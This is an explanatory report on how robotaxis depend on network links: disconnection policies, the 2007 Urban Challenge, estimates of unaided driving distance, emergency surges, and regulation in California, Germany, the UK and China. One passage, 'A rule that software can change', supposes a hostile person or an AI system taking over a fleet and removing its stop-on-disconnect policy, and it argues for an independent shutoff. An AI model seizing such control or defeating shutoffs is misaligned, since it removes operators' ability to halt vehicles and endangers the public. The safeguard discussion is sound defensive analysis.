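A driverless car may stop when it loses its link because its designers chose that response, even if it can still drive. *HALO* (2025) describes a program that brings a driverless race car gradually to a halt when any of several checks fails. After a hardware fault, the advice is to abandon the run and return the car to the pits. The car also halts if it loses a regular signal from its base station, but it may carry on once the signal returns. Nobody repairs the car in the meantime, so it could have kept driving without the signal.

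Robotaxis that stop when they lose their link may be in the same position, depending partly on how far they would have to go. Without a link, a car might drive well for a few minutes but fail to finish a trip, or finish the trip but be unable to operate for a full day.

### Stopping by choice

Motional comes closest to saying that it chooses to have its cars stop, since it attributes the stop to "an abundance of caution" and a wish to keep track of its fleet. In its letter to Markey, it also wrote that its system can still operate safely when communications are poor.

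Staying aware of the fleet is a good reason to have a disconnected car park, because a company that has lost contact with a car can't tell whether the rider is ill or the car has crashed. A car that parks promptly stays close to its last reported position, while one that drives on at 25 mph could be anywhere within about four miles after ten minutes. But parking doesn't restore the connection, and driving on probably would if the car is in a coverage gap.

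Zoox made a stronger claim, that its system "has the capability to fully operate" without a connection to its remote staff. But its example is an automated pullover, which ends a trip early. The claim also covers only the connection to staff, and a robotaxi that lost that connection might still get information about road closures and trips from a fleet server. Elsewhere in its letter, Zoox wrote that the system contacts staff only "when it needs additional input". Both statements can be true if "operate" means driving and stopping safely, and the additional input is for getting past a particular obstacle. On that reading, Zoox has not promised that a robotaxi without a link would reach its destination.

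Waymo's response to the San Francisco blackout also suggests that its cars' reliance on remote help was partly the company's choice. Within days, Waymo announced a fleetwide software update that would let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. The update added no sensors, so if it let the cars cross with less help, they had previously waited partly because of how cautious Waymo had set them to be.

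A company can program its cars to continue in more situations without help, but they may then make more mistakes. When a company says that a car can't continue alone, it often means that the car can't do so at a risk the company accepts. The line between what a car can't do and what the company doesn't allow therefore depends on how much risk the company tolerates. A remotely driven car with no automated driving system, by contrast, can't drive to its destination without a link.

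### The 2007 Urban Challenge

In 2007, cars followed a route through traffic without remote guidance at a public race called the Urban Challenge. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency, held the race on November 3 at a former air force base in Victorville, California. DARPA required the vehicles to drive with "no human driver and no remote control". Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Urban Challenge* (2006) describes the task as driving 60 miles through traffic in less than six hours while obeying traffic law.

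The teams received a digital map of the roads shortly before the race, but they got the list of checkpoints their car had to visit only five minutes before its start. Each car therefore had to find its own way between the checkpoints. Eleven robotic vehicles set off among 30 cars with professional drivers, and six finished. Stanford University's car crossed the line first, after just over four hours.

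The cars did have a radio link, which let the driver of a DARPA vehicle following each one stop it from a distance. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the three commands, none of which gave a car directions to a destination. "Pause" brought the car quickly to a controlled stop, and "run" let it resume five seconds later. "Disable" shut it down so that a later "run" command had no effect.

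Even so, officials made some decisions for the cars. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues describe in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why it Happened* how Cornell University's car pulled out to pass a queue and met another robot coming toward it. Officials paused both, then released the other car first to let it drive past. Later they paused a slow car so that a faster one could overtake it, but the faster car began to change lanes into the paused one, and officials had to stop it too. Teams could also recover and reposition their cars between the three missions, so the longest stretch without that kind of help averaged about 20 miles.

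A robotaxi stuck behind a stationary vehicle today might contact remote staff. The car from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) relied on a rule in its software. After ten seconds, the software let the car leave the center of the lane, checked for oncoming traffic and looked for a way around. Without such a rule, a car could wait forever behind a parked truck. But Cornell's car got into trouble when it chose to pass on its own, and a public street also has cyclists, as well as pedestrians who might step out from behind the truck.

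The race is good evidence that a car can find a route and drive it through simple traffic without a network, even with the computers of 2007. But it does little to show that a car can do so safely enough for the public. Five of the 11 finalists didn't finish, and officials stopped one truck moments before it would have driven into a building.

Driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars also steer and brake with onboard sensors and computers. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) gives adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as examples. But the person in the driver's seat has to supervise these systems and supplies the judgment that a robotaxi may request from remote staff. The systems show that a car can control its motion without a link, which operators and most of their critics already accept.

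### What a car can't work out alone

Some scenes are too confusing for the automated driving system, with or without a link. Tandon and colleagues describe a driverless car that stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026 and blocked an ambulance crew. Human drivers at such a scene use uniforms, gestures and flashing lights to work out who is in charge. The training data for driving software contains few examples of such scenes. Without a link, the car cannot get help from a remote human, and waiting may not make the scene any clearer.

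The same survey cites testimony that driverless cars in California drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. Those cars should have stopped, so a rule to keep driving without a link might have made matters worse. Even with a perfect link, remote staff can't resolve every situation. Motional wrote that when its staff can't, the vehicle stays put and the company may send a crew.

A closure missing from the stored map is a lesser obstacle if the car recognizes the barrier. At the Urban Challenge's qualifying event, officials blocked roads, and the cars had to notice the block, make a U-turn and find another route. A robotaxi with a map of the whole city could do the same. It would lose some time because it would have to find each barrier by driving up to it, while connected vehicles may share the positions of construction barriers in near real time, as Goodall notes. A closure that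 the car's sensors misread would cause more serious trouble, and Waymo's recall over cars that had entered closed freeway lanes suggests that this is still a problem.

Reaching the address may not be enough either. Tandon and colleagues give the example of a car that stops correctly beside a curb ramp without detecting that construction equipment is blocking it, so a passenger who uses a wheelchair can't get out there. The passenger could use a link to request help from staff, but a car without one needs a way to take instructions directly from the passenger, such as a button for "drive on and try the next corner".

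A robotaxi without a link gets no new passengers, because requests come through the fleet server. It also gets no instructions about where and when to charge, but the company could store those on board, for example as a rule to return to a particular depot when the battery falls to 20 percent. A delivery van with a fixed round could store all its stops in the morning, much as the 2007 cars stored their checkpoints. A taxi company can't do the same with ride requests, because it doesn't know in the morning who will want a ride in the afternoon.

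### The chance of getting there without help

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how far a car could go without a link. Suppose a car truly needs help once every *N* miles on average and is equally likely to need it on any mile. If *N* is 50, the car has a 1 percent chance of needing help in each half mile. A five-mile trip has ten half miles, so the chance of finishing it without needing help is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent. Dividing the trip into shorter and shorter steps brings the result closer to e^(−*d*/*N*), where *d* is the distance in miles and e is about 2.718.

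The table applies the formula to four distances. One mile represents a few minutes of driving, five miles a short city trip, and the last row a day of driving. In February 2026, Waymo's 3,000 cars drove about four million miles a week, or about 190 miles per car per day.

| Distance without help | Help needed every 5 miles | Every 50 miles | Every 500 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
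| 5 miles | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 miles | almost 0% | 14% | 82% |
| 190 miles | almost 0% | 2% | 68% |

By the figures in the middle column, a car that loses its link at the start of a five-mile trip will probably arrive, but one that works all day without a link will almost certainly get stuck. People can therefore disagree about whether the same car drives by itself. An even chance of completing a 190-mile day requires an *N* of about 274 miles, and a 99 percent chance requires almost 19,000.

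A company also has to think about the whole fleet. A single passenger might accept a 99 percent chance of finishing a trip, but at half a million rides a week, the other 1 percent would leave 5,000 cars a week stuck with nobody to advise them. So a company could sensibly program its cars to pull over when they lose the link, even if it concludes that they are good enough to finish most trips without one.

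*N* combines every reason for needing help. If a car meets a scene it can't resolve once every 100 miles and a closure it can't pass once every 400, it needs help five times in 400 miles, or once every 80. If the company fixed the closure problem, the car would still need help once every 100 miles.

### Why nobody outside the companies knows *N*

The few public figures differ enormously, partly because they count different things. Cruise's 2023 figure of help every four to five miles includes requests that its cars made before they were sure they needed an answer. Goodall assumed that a vehicle needs help once every 397 hours, or about 9,900 miles at 25 mph. That was how often Waymo's California test cars "disengaged" in 2018, meaning that automated driving ended and the person on board took over. A car's chance of getting through a 190-mile day without needing help is practically zero if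 *N* is five and 98 percent if *N* is 9,900.

Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before anyone answers, so the number of requests doesn't show how often a car needs help. "Vast majority" could mean 90 percent or 99 percent. Suppose a car sends a request every five miles on average. If it resolves 90 percent of them alone, it needs help every 50 miles and has a 14 percent chance of covering 100 miles without it. If it resolves 99 percent, it needs help every 500 miles and has an 82 percent chance of covering the same distance without it.

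Waymo's staffing doesn't narrow the range much, since its 70 agents could have handled requests that came about as often as Cruise's. Waymo's letter mentions detailed records of requests by city and time of day, which are much better data, but the company keeps them confidential.

Even with those records, *N* would depend on the car's surroundings and its rules. It should be high on a familiar suburban street at 3 a.m. and much lower downtown during a street fair. If a delivery van blocks the road, a car that waits ten minutes for it to leave may need no help, while one that gives up after one minute will. A car could also raise its *N* by taking more risks, as MIT's car did in 2007. To be useful, the figure would therefore have to be reported with the place, the conditions and the number of mistakes the car made.

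### Why the average fails in an emergency

The formula assumes that each need for help arises independently of the others, like rolls of a die. Researchers often make this assumption because it keeps the mathematics simple. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), for example, treats vehicles that need a remote supervisor as independent arrivals at highway on-ramps.

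In ordinary service, the moments when vehicles need help probably cluster a little, so fewer trips are affected. Suppose vehicles need help 100 times over 1,000 trips of five miles each. If those moments are spread at random, about 95 trips are affected. If they come in groups of ten on the same trip, because a few trips pass through a badly marked construction zone, only ten trips are affected and the other 99 percent need no help.

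Requests for remote help cluster in an emergency, which is much worse than having them spread out. Suppose that 500 cars each start a five-mile trip. If cars normally need help once every 500 miles on average, about five of them will need it. If a blackout or an earthquake cuts that average to five miles, about 316 will, all within the same half hour or so. That surge barely changes the annual average. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reported that the number of dark intersections in San Francisco rose far beyond what Waymo's system normally handles.

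Goodall shows that a staff sized for average demand would be overwhelmed if too many vehicles needed help at once. He assumes five minutes of help every 397 hours and estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. At an average moment, about 2,500 of the 12 million vehicles on the road would be getting help. But if every vehicle then on the road in Boston needed help at the same time, that city alone would produce 147,000 requests. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) drops the assumption that requests are independent and calculates how many operators a driverless taxi fleet would need when they arrive in groups. It still finds large potential savings in staff, but a company has to know how big the groups can get.

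The link is also more likely to fail in such an emergency, so a car is most likely to lose its connection when it is least likely to manage without one. A 90 percent chance of finishing an ordinary trip therefore can't be used to predict how the car would do in a blackout.

### The closest thing to a public test

No company appears to have published a test in which it cut a driverless vehicle's link and let the vehicle try to reach its destination. The nearest equivalents come from trucking. In July 2025, Houston-based Bot Auto sent a truck about 40 miles in 55 minutes with nobody in the cab and no remote assistance, according to Transport Topics' *Bot Auto Masters First Public Roads Validation in Houston*. In April 2026, a Bot Auto truck carried a commercial load 230 miles from Houston to a stop south of Dallas. Cannon's *No driver, no remote pilot, no problem* reports that the truck left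 at 1:16 a.m., arrived at 4:57 and needed no remote intervention.

The longer run allows a rough estimate of *N*. If the truck needed help every 77 miles on average, it would have had only a 5 percent chance of covering 230 miles without any, so its true *N* on that road, in those conditions, is probably higher. But a company is more likely to announce a run that went well, and city streets would be much harder than a freeway at night.

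The truck also kept its data connection. A company spokesperson told Cannon that staff used it to watch the load and that several vehicles traveled with the truck. After a serious problem, the truck would have left the highway and then notified emergency services and headquarters. Only the notification would have needed a connection.

After the 2025 run, Bot Auto's chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, told FreightWaves that repeating the same trip would be like taking selfies every day at base camp (*One small step for Bot Auto, one giant leap for autonomous trucking*). That makes sense for an engineer who wants to move on to harder roads, but measuring how often a truck needs help requires repetition. To show with the same confidence that a truck needs help less than once in 5,000 miles, Bot Auto would have to drive about 15,000 miles without help, or 65 trips like the one to Dallas.

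Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, has made the most direct claim. Its technology chief, Andreas Wendel, said in ASME's *Q&A: Andreas Wendel on Self-Driving Trucks* that the trucks "do not need any connectivity" and that the onboard computer makes all the decisions. The interview is undated, but Kodiak was still testing with people in the driver's seat at the time. According to MarketBeat, by the end of 2025 Kodiak's customers had 20 trucks that had worked more than 10,700 paid hours with nobody in the cab and no continuous remote monitoring. This is the best evidence that a driverless vehicle can do a regular job with little attention from people. But a truck can still have a link and request help when nobody is watching it continuously, and the hours don't show how often these trucks asked for it.

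Robotaxi companies could learn a lot without disconnecting any cars. If a car finishes a trip without using an answer from staff, it could have made that trip without their advice. The share of such trips, broken down by length and neighborhood, would directly measure what the formula estimates. Companies with logs as detailed as Waymo's could probably calculate it in an afternoon.

However, logs can't show every way a car depends on its link. A car may have finished thousands of trips without remote advice while a program on board relied on a server reply every few seconds. Engineers might discover this only when the server fails, which is one possible explanation for the Wuhan stall. A direct test would disconnect a car completely, with a safety driver on board, and see whether it can finish ordinary trips. The companies have the cars, drivers and test routes for this, and the results would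 be more convincing than further letters to senators.

### A rule that software can change

Many robotaxis stop when they lose their connection because of a software policy, not a physical limit. The car still has working sensors, computers and a charged battery, so it could probably drive for minutes and perhaps finish a trip. If a hostile person or an AI system took control of a fleet and could change the driving software, they could in principle remove this policy too. Cutting the connection should therefore not be a company's only way to stop its cars, and a shutoff that works independently of the driving software would be a stronger safeguard. The policy also means that any loss of connection, accidental or deliberate, can halt a whole fleet. Without it, drained batteries and scenes that the cars can't resolve would eventually stop many of them, but not reliably quickly or in a safe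 place.

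## What the law requires of the link and of the fallback

California and Germany both require a driverless vehicle to have a communication link, however well it could drive without one, so part of the dependence on the network is a legal duty. A company could change a software policy that makes its cars stop when they lose contact, but the law would still require the link.

### California's link requirement

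In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. The DMV has required a link since its first rules for driverless vehicles took effect in April 2018. On April 28, 2026, it adopted revised rules, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the most significant update since 2018.

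The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for commercial service. A company must certify that each driverless vehicle has a link for requesting remote support and reporting its location and status. Passenger vehicles also need two-way communication with riders. While a vehicle drives with nobody in the driver's seat, the company must continuously monitor both the vehicle and the link, using a "redundant communications network". The rules don't define "redundant", so two carriers that share masts and fiber might qualify.

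The monitoring duty may explain some of the caution in the companies' own policies. The rules don't say that a car has to stop when it loses its signal, but a company can't monitor a car that drives for ten minutes without one, so a careful lawyer might advise parking it.

A company must also certify that it continually updates its maps as roads change. A vehicle on the road can receive news of a sudden closure only over the network.

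### What California requires when the link fails

California mainly requires the company to describe in advance what will happen if the link fails. An applicant must explain which backups and driving capabilities the vehicle has if the link fails or weakens, and what the staff do once the vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition. The rules don't set a time limit for detecting the loss, a maximum distance the vehicle may drive afterward, or a minimum standard for the stopping place.

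Another provision comes closer to such a standard by requiring the company to describe how the vehicle makes a controlled stop, which includes moving it a safe distance from the travel lanes "to the extent practicable". But this applies when the automated driving system fails in a way that endangers people. A car that has lost only its link still has a working driving system, so a company could argue that the provision doesn't cover it. The DMV also adopted SAE's 2021 definition of a minimal risk condition, which lets a vehicle stop in its own lane.

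The DMV learns more about the link than the public does. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose definitions also apply to commercial service, requires a safety case, the company's structured argument that its vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. The company's description of that case must give the average and maximum latency between vehicle and remote assistant, and explain how it tested that its operations can cope with the delay. Markey's office could not get latency figures from Aurora or Tesla. Companies don't have to submit all their evidence to the DMV, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, but they must describe how that evidence supports the safety case.

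### Thirty seconds to answer, no deadline to move

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, is meant to help police officers, firefighters and dispatchers get driverless vehicles out of the way. Under the DMV rules that implement it, companies with vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds have had to certify since July 1, 2026 that someone who knows the vehicle's situation will answer their emergency line within 30 seconds. An officer near the vehicle must be able to reach such a person just as fast through a voice device. The staff must be able to immobilize the vehicle, move it as the officer directs or let the officer move it.

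If Waymo had met this standard during the San Francisco blackout, the dispatchers would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes in total for answers to their 31 calls. But the rules set a deadline only for answering, so a company could pick up in ten seconds, send a tow truck an hour later and still comply with that rule.

Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, and the company must pass that instruction to its fleet within two minutes. The rules set no deadline for the vehicles to leave. The DMV had proposed a broader duty but narrowed it after commenters objected that it went beyond AB 1777.

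Most of these measures need a working connection. If the network is down, the voice device may not reach anyone, and a vehicle won't receive the instruction to leave. Police and firefighters could still move a vehicle that has an override system for them, but the rules don't require one. Such a system carries security risks, but it could be the only quick way to clear a street during a communications failure, so leaving it optional is a serious gap.

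### Staffing without a fixed ratio

California requires a company to describe how it assigns requests to remote assistants and how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time, but it doesn't set a number of vehicles per assistant. This seems better than a fixed ratio, which might require too many people on a quiet night and too few in a blackout. But outsiders can't judge whether a company's method allows for a surge in requests unless they can see the method.

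The DMV also aligned its definitions of remote assistants and remote drivers with SAE's after comments from the industry. The distinction between the two roles, which critics dispute, is now part of state law and determines who may do the work.

A remote driver needs a DMV permit, a license held for at least three years and a nearly clean record, with no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs training, certification for each type of request and a valid driver's license. The DMV told the legislative committee that a foreign license counts, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can qualify.

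An assistant who tells a car that a red light is green can thus have weaker qualifications than someone who steers a stuck car to the curb at walking pace. A poor driving record seems relevant to both jobs, because both require judgments about traffic, though only the second requires skill at steering.

### Which stops companies must report

The revised rules require companies to report quarterly on "immobilizations", including how long each vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's vehicles were immobilized at the same time. Previously, the DMV knew about immobilizations only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly.

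However, a stop counts only if it is in a travel lane and ends with someone retrieving the vehicle or driving it, on site or remotely. A car that waits 40 minutes for advice and then drives on doesn't count. More than 96 percent of Waymo's 1,593 stops in the blackout ended with the car driving on, so fewer than 64 would have counted. The reports will therefore show how often people have to retrieve or drive the cars, but they will show much less about how often cars block a street while they wait for advice.

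### The freeway ban and the recall

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. The ban covers its permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, attributes the ban to two incidents. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers on Highway 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also paused freeway driving in other states.

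*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the federal recall notice. Waymo's cars had at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6. The company updated its software on November 6 to reduce the problem, but a few days later three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The remedy is a software update, so the cars can stay in service.

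The reported reasons for the ban and the recalls concern what the cars recognized and how they responded, not remote assistance or a lost connection. Remote staff might still have played a part if a car requested advice before it entered a closure, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

The recall may also make the cars more dependent on updates sent over the link. If a car can misread a row of cones, warning it about the closure before it arrives would make it safer, but for short-notice closures the warning has to come over the network.

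The ban is also an early use of the DMV's new powers. Previously the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it worked with Cruise on a voluntary 50 percent cut in Cruise's fleet. It can now restrict the number of vehicles in an area, the types of road or the hours of service. It must lift a restriction once the company convinces it that the problem is fixed.

The rules also let the DMV immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system. Rivers reported that the November recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, so the DMV apparently had grounds to stop the company's whole California fleet once Waymo had filed the recall. The narrower freeway ban was already in force by then, and it seems more proportionate because the closed-lane incidents happened on freeways.

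### Germany, the United Kingdom and the United Nations

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is stricter about lost connections. A driverless vehicle must maintain sufficiently stable radio connections, particularly to its "technical supervision", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve maneuvers. If the connection breaks, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition, even if nothing else is wrong. The law defines that condition as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, which is more demanding than SAE's definition. The law doesn't specify how long the connection must be lost, so whether a vehicle must stop if it loses its connection in a short tunnel depends on how the authorities apply the rule.

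German law also requires a human decision in some everyday situations. If a parked truck blocks the lane, for example, the vehicle might be able to pass only by crossing a solid line, which would break traffic law. It then has to stop and propose a maneuver, and the technical supervisor decides whether to approve it. The vehicle therefore needs its network link even if its software could pass the truck safely. In California, companies can decide when their cars request confirmation. German law doesn't require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously, and it sets no limit on the number of vehicles per supervisor.

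The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves most of the detail to later regulations. It provides for licensed operators who are responsible for detecting and dealing with problems when nobody on board is in charge. An operator could hardly do this without a link, but the act sets no technical standard for one. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody controls it or monitors it with a view to intervening immediately, so Vay's remotely driven cars would not count.

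UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically while a person sits in the driver's seat. If that person doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must carry out a minimal risk maneuver. The car doesn't need remote staff for this, so the regulation barely covers losing contact with them. The UN's newer work on driverless systems relies mainly on safety cases, audits of manufacturers and tests.

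| Rules | Is a link required? | What must happen if it fails? | How must the company provide staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, with continuous monitoring | The vehicle follows the fallback that the company described | Trained and licensed; the company explains how it sets the number |
| Germany | Yes, to technical supervision | The vehicle stops in the safest possible place | A technical supervisor; no fixed ratio |
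| United Kingdom | The act leaves this to regulations | The act leaves this to regulations | A licensed operator handles problems |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Not to remote staff | Not applicable | None; a person is in the driver's seat |

### China's ratio and its permit freeze

A trial guide that China's transport ministry issued in 2023 allows fully driverless taxis to use remote safety staff in approved areas, with at least one person for every three vehicles. For 1,000 cars in service, that means at least 334 people on duty. Waymo had about 70 people on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026.

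With that many remote staff, a company could answer a surge of requests much faster. But staff can't help a car that receives no messages, so a staffing ratio wouldn't have prevented the Wuhan stall if the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers.

China temporarily stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after that stall. A freeze limits how many more cars a similar fault could affect, but it doesn't repair those already in service. It is unclear what companies had to prove to get permits again. Without a published cause for the stall, outsiders can't judge whether any review dealt with it. In Wuhan, Apollo Go was still testing in November ahead of a phased return.

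### Proposals for larger fleets

In February 2026, SFMTA asked the utilities commission to work with the DMV to require emergency plans suited to the size of each company's driverless fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies, test the plans in tabletop and on-road exercises, and update them as their fleets grow. They would also have to give local authorities the number, duration and location of stoppages on request. The city wants the plans to cover widespread communications outages as well as power cuts and earthquakes.

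The city wants this to be mandatory because, it argues, companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit decision. The commission is considering the request in a proceeding it opened in August 2025. Meanwhile, it has continued to approve other filings, including one that Waymo submitted in January, with the approval effective August 14 (CPUC, 2026). If the city is right, each such approval removes some of the pressure to cooperate.

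Koopman and Cummings have called for extra permits for large fleets, which would fill a gap in California's rules. A company needs new DMV approval to drive on a different type of road, in a new area or at other hours, or to add another vehicle model, but not to add more vehicles. Waymo's plan to grow to 20,000 vehicles would therefore not by itself require new approval, although expected fleet size may appear in a safety case.

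The threshold is difficult to set. A limit of 1,000 vehicles per company would not restrict three companies with 900 each in the same city, even though a blackout would affect all 2,700 at once. A limit on the number of vehicles in an area would match the risk better, but regulators would have to divide the allowance among competitors.

The federal bill that Markey was preparing in March 2026 could at least make the companies report the same figures, such as requests for help per thousand miles.

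San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary a few weeks after the Fourth of July gridlock. According to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), he argued that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He wants companies to prove before deployment that they can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup games.

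Lurie has little authority over robotaxis, but the DMV could already act on part of his request. After an event goes badly, it can limit how many of the company's vehicles may operate in an area, which could include the waterfront at the next fireworks show. It has no rule requiring a company to show that it is ready before the first failure. To apply to Waymo, such a rule would have to cover companies that already have permits.

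### Confidentiality and national rules

Waymo's main objection to publishing detailed data has been that competitors could use it. It even made that argument about the number of blackout stops, which it later published. San Francisco still can't see the detailed reports that Waymo files with the utilities commission, so it doesn't know how long the stops lasted or how close they were to fire stations.

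The city replies that the stops happen on public roads and affect public services. It has asked the commission to reject the confidentiality claims for stoppage events and to list the data that should normally be public. It wants to settle this early because ride-hailing companies have been fighting similar disputes for more than a decade.

The competitive concern is reasonable for live vehicle positions, which would reveal where a company expects customers. It is much weaker for the length and location of stops made several months ago. The city could plan well enough with old data, and a company could share more sensitive details only with emergency planners.

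The industry's trade group, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, has also long argued for a federal framework instead of differing state laws. The argument is strongest for trucks, which may cross several states in one trip. A single set of national requirements for emergency phone lines would also help police in places that seldom see a driverless vehicle.

But there is no federal rule on remote assistance yet. If Congress overrode the state rules before writing its own, companies would no longer have to keep a monitored link or answer the fire department within 30 seconds. A federal minimum that lets states add requirements for emergencies would avoid this, though companies would still face some differences between states.

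California's rules may also change. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm publication, reports that the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action against the rules and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn or negate them.

### No proof for a whole fleet

None of these rules expressly requires a company to prove that its whole fleet can clear the road when the network is down. California requires a description of what each vehicle can do without its link. The safety case must also describe how the company tests its incident plans, but a tabletop exercise can be enough. The DMV can withhold a permit until it is satisfied with the company's testing, so it could probably insist on a disconnection test, though the rules don't oblige it to. Germany's duty to stop in the safest possible place applies to each vehicle separately.

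Even if each car is likely to get out of the travel lanes after losing contact, some may block traffic when many lose contact at once. Suppose 829 cars, the number that operated in the blackout area, all lost contact at the same time. If each had a 99 percent chance of getting out of the travel lanes, about eight would remain in them. At 95 percent, about 41 would remain.

The cars would also compete for space. At 6 meters each, 829 cars need about 5 kilometers of free curb, and without a fleet server nobody can assign them different places. A car that parks easily in a test on an empty street may be unable to park when other cars from its fleet have taken every nearby space.

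A regulator could check how single cars perform with about 300 trials. If a company disconnected cars that many times in varied places and every one cleared the lane, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that the true success rate was at least 99 percent. Testing cars separately would miss competition for parking and any fault that affects all the cars together. To test for these, the company would have to switch off the fleet server for a group of cars in one neighborhood, with safety drivers on board, and use the results to simulate a larger fleet. The regulator would also need to limit how many cars may remain in traffic and for how long, since a large fleet is unlikely to get every car to the curb.
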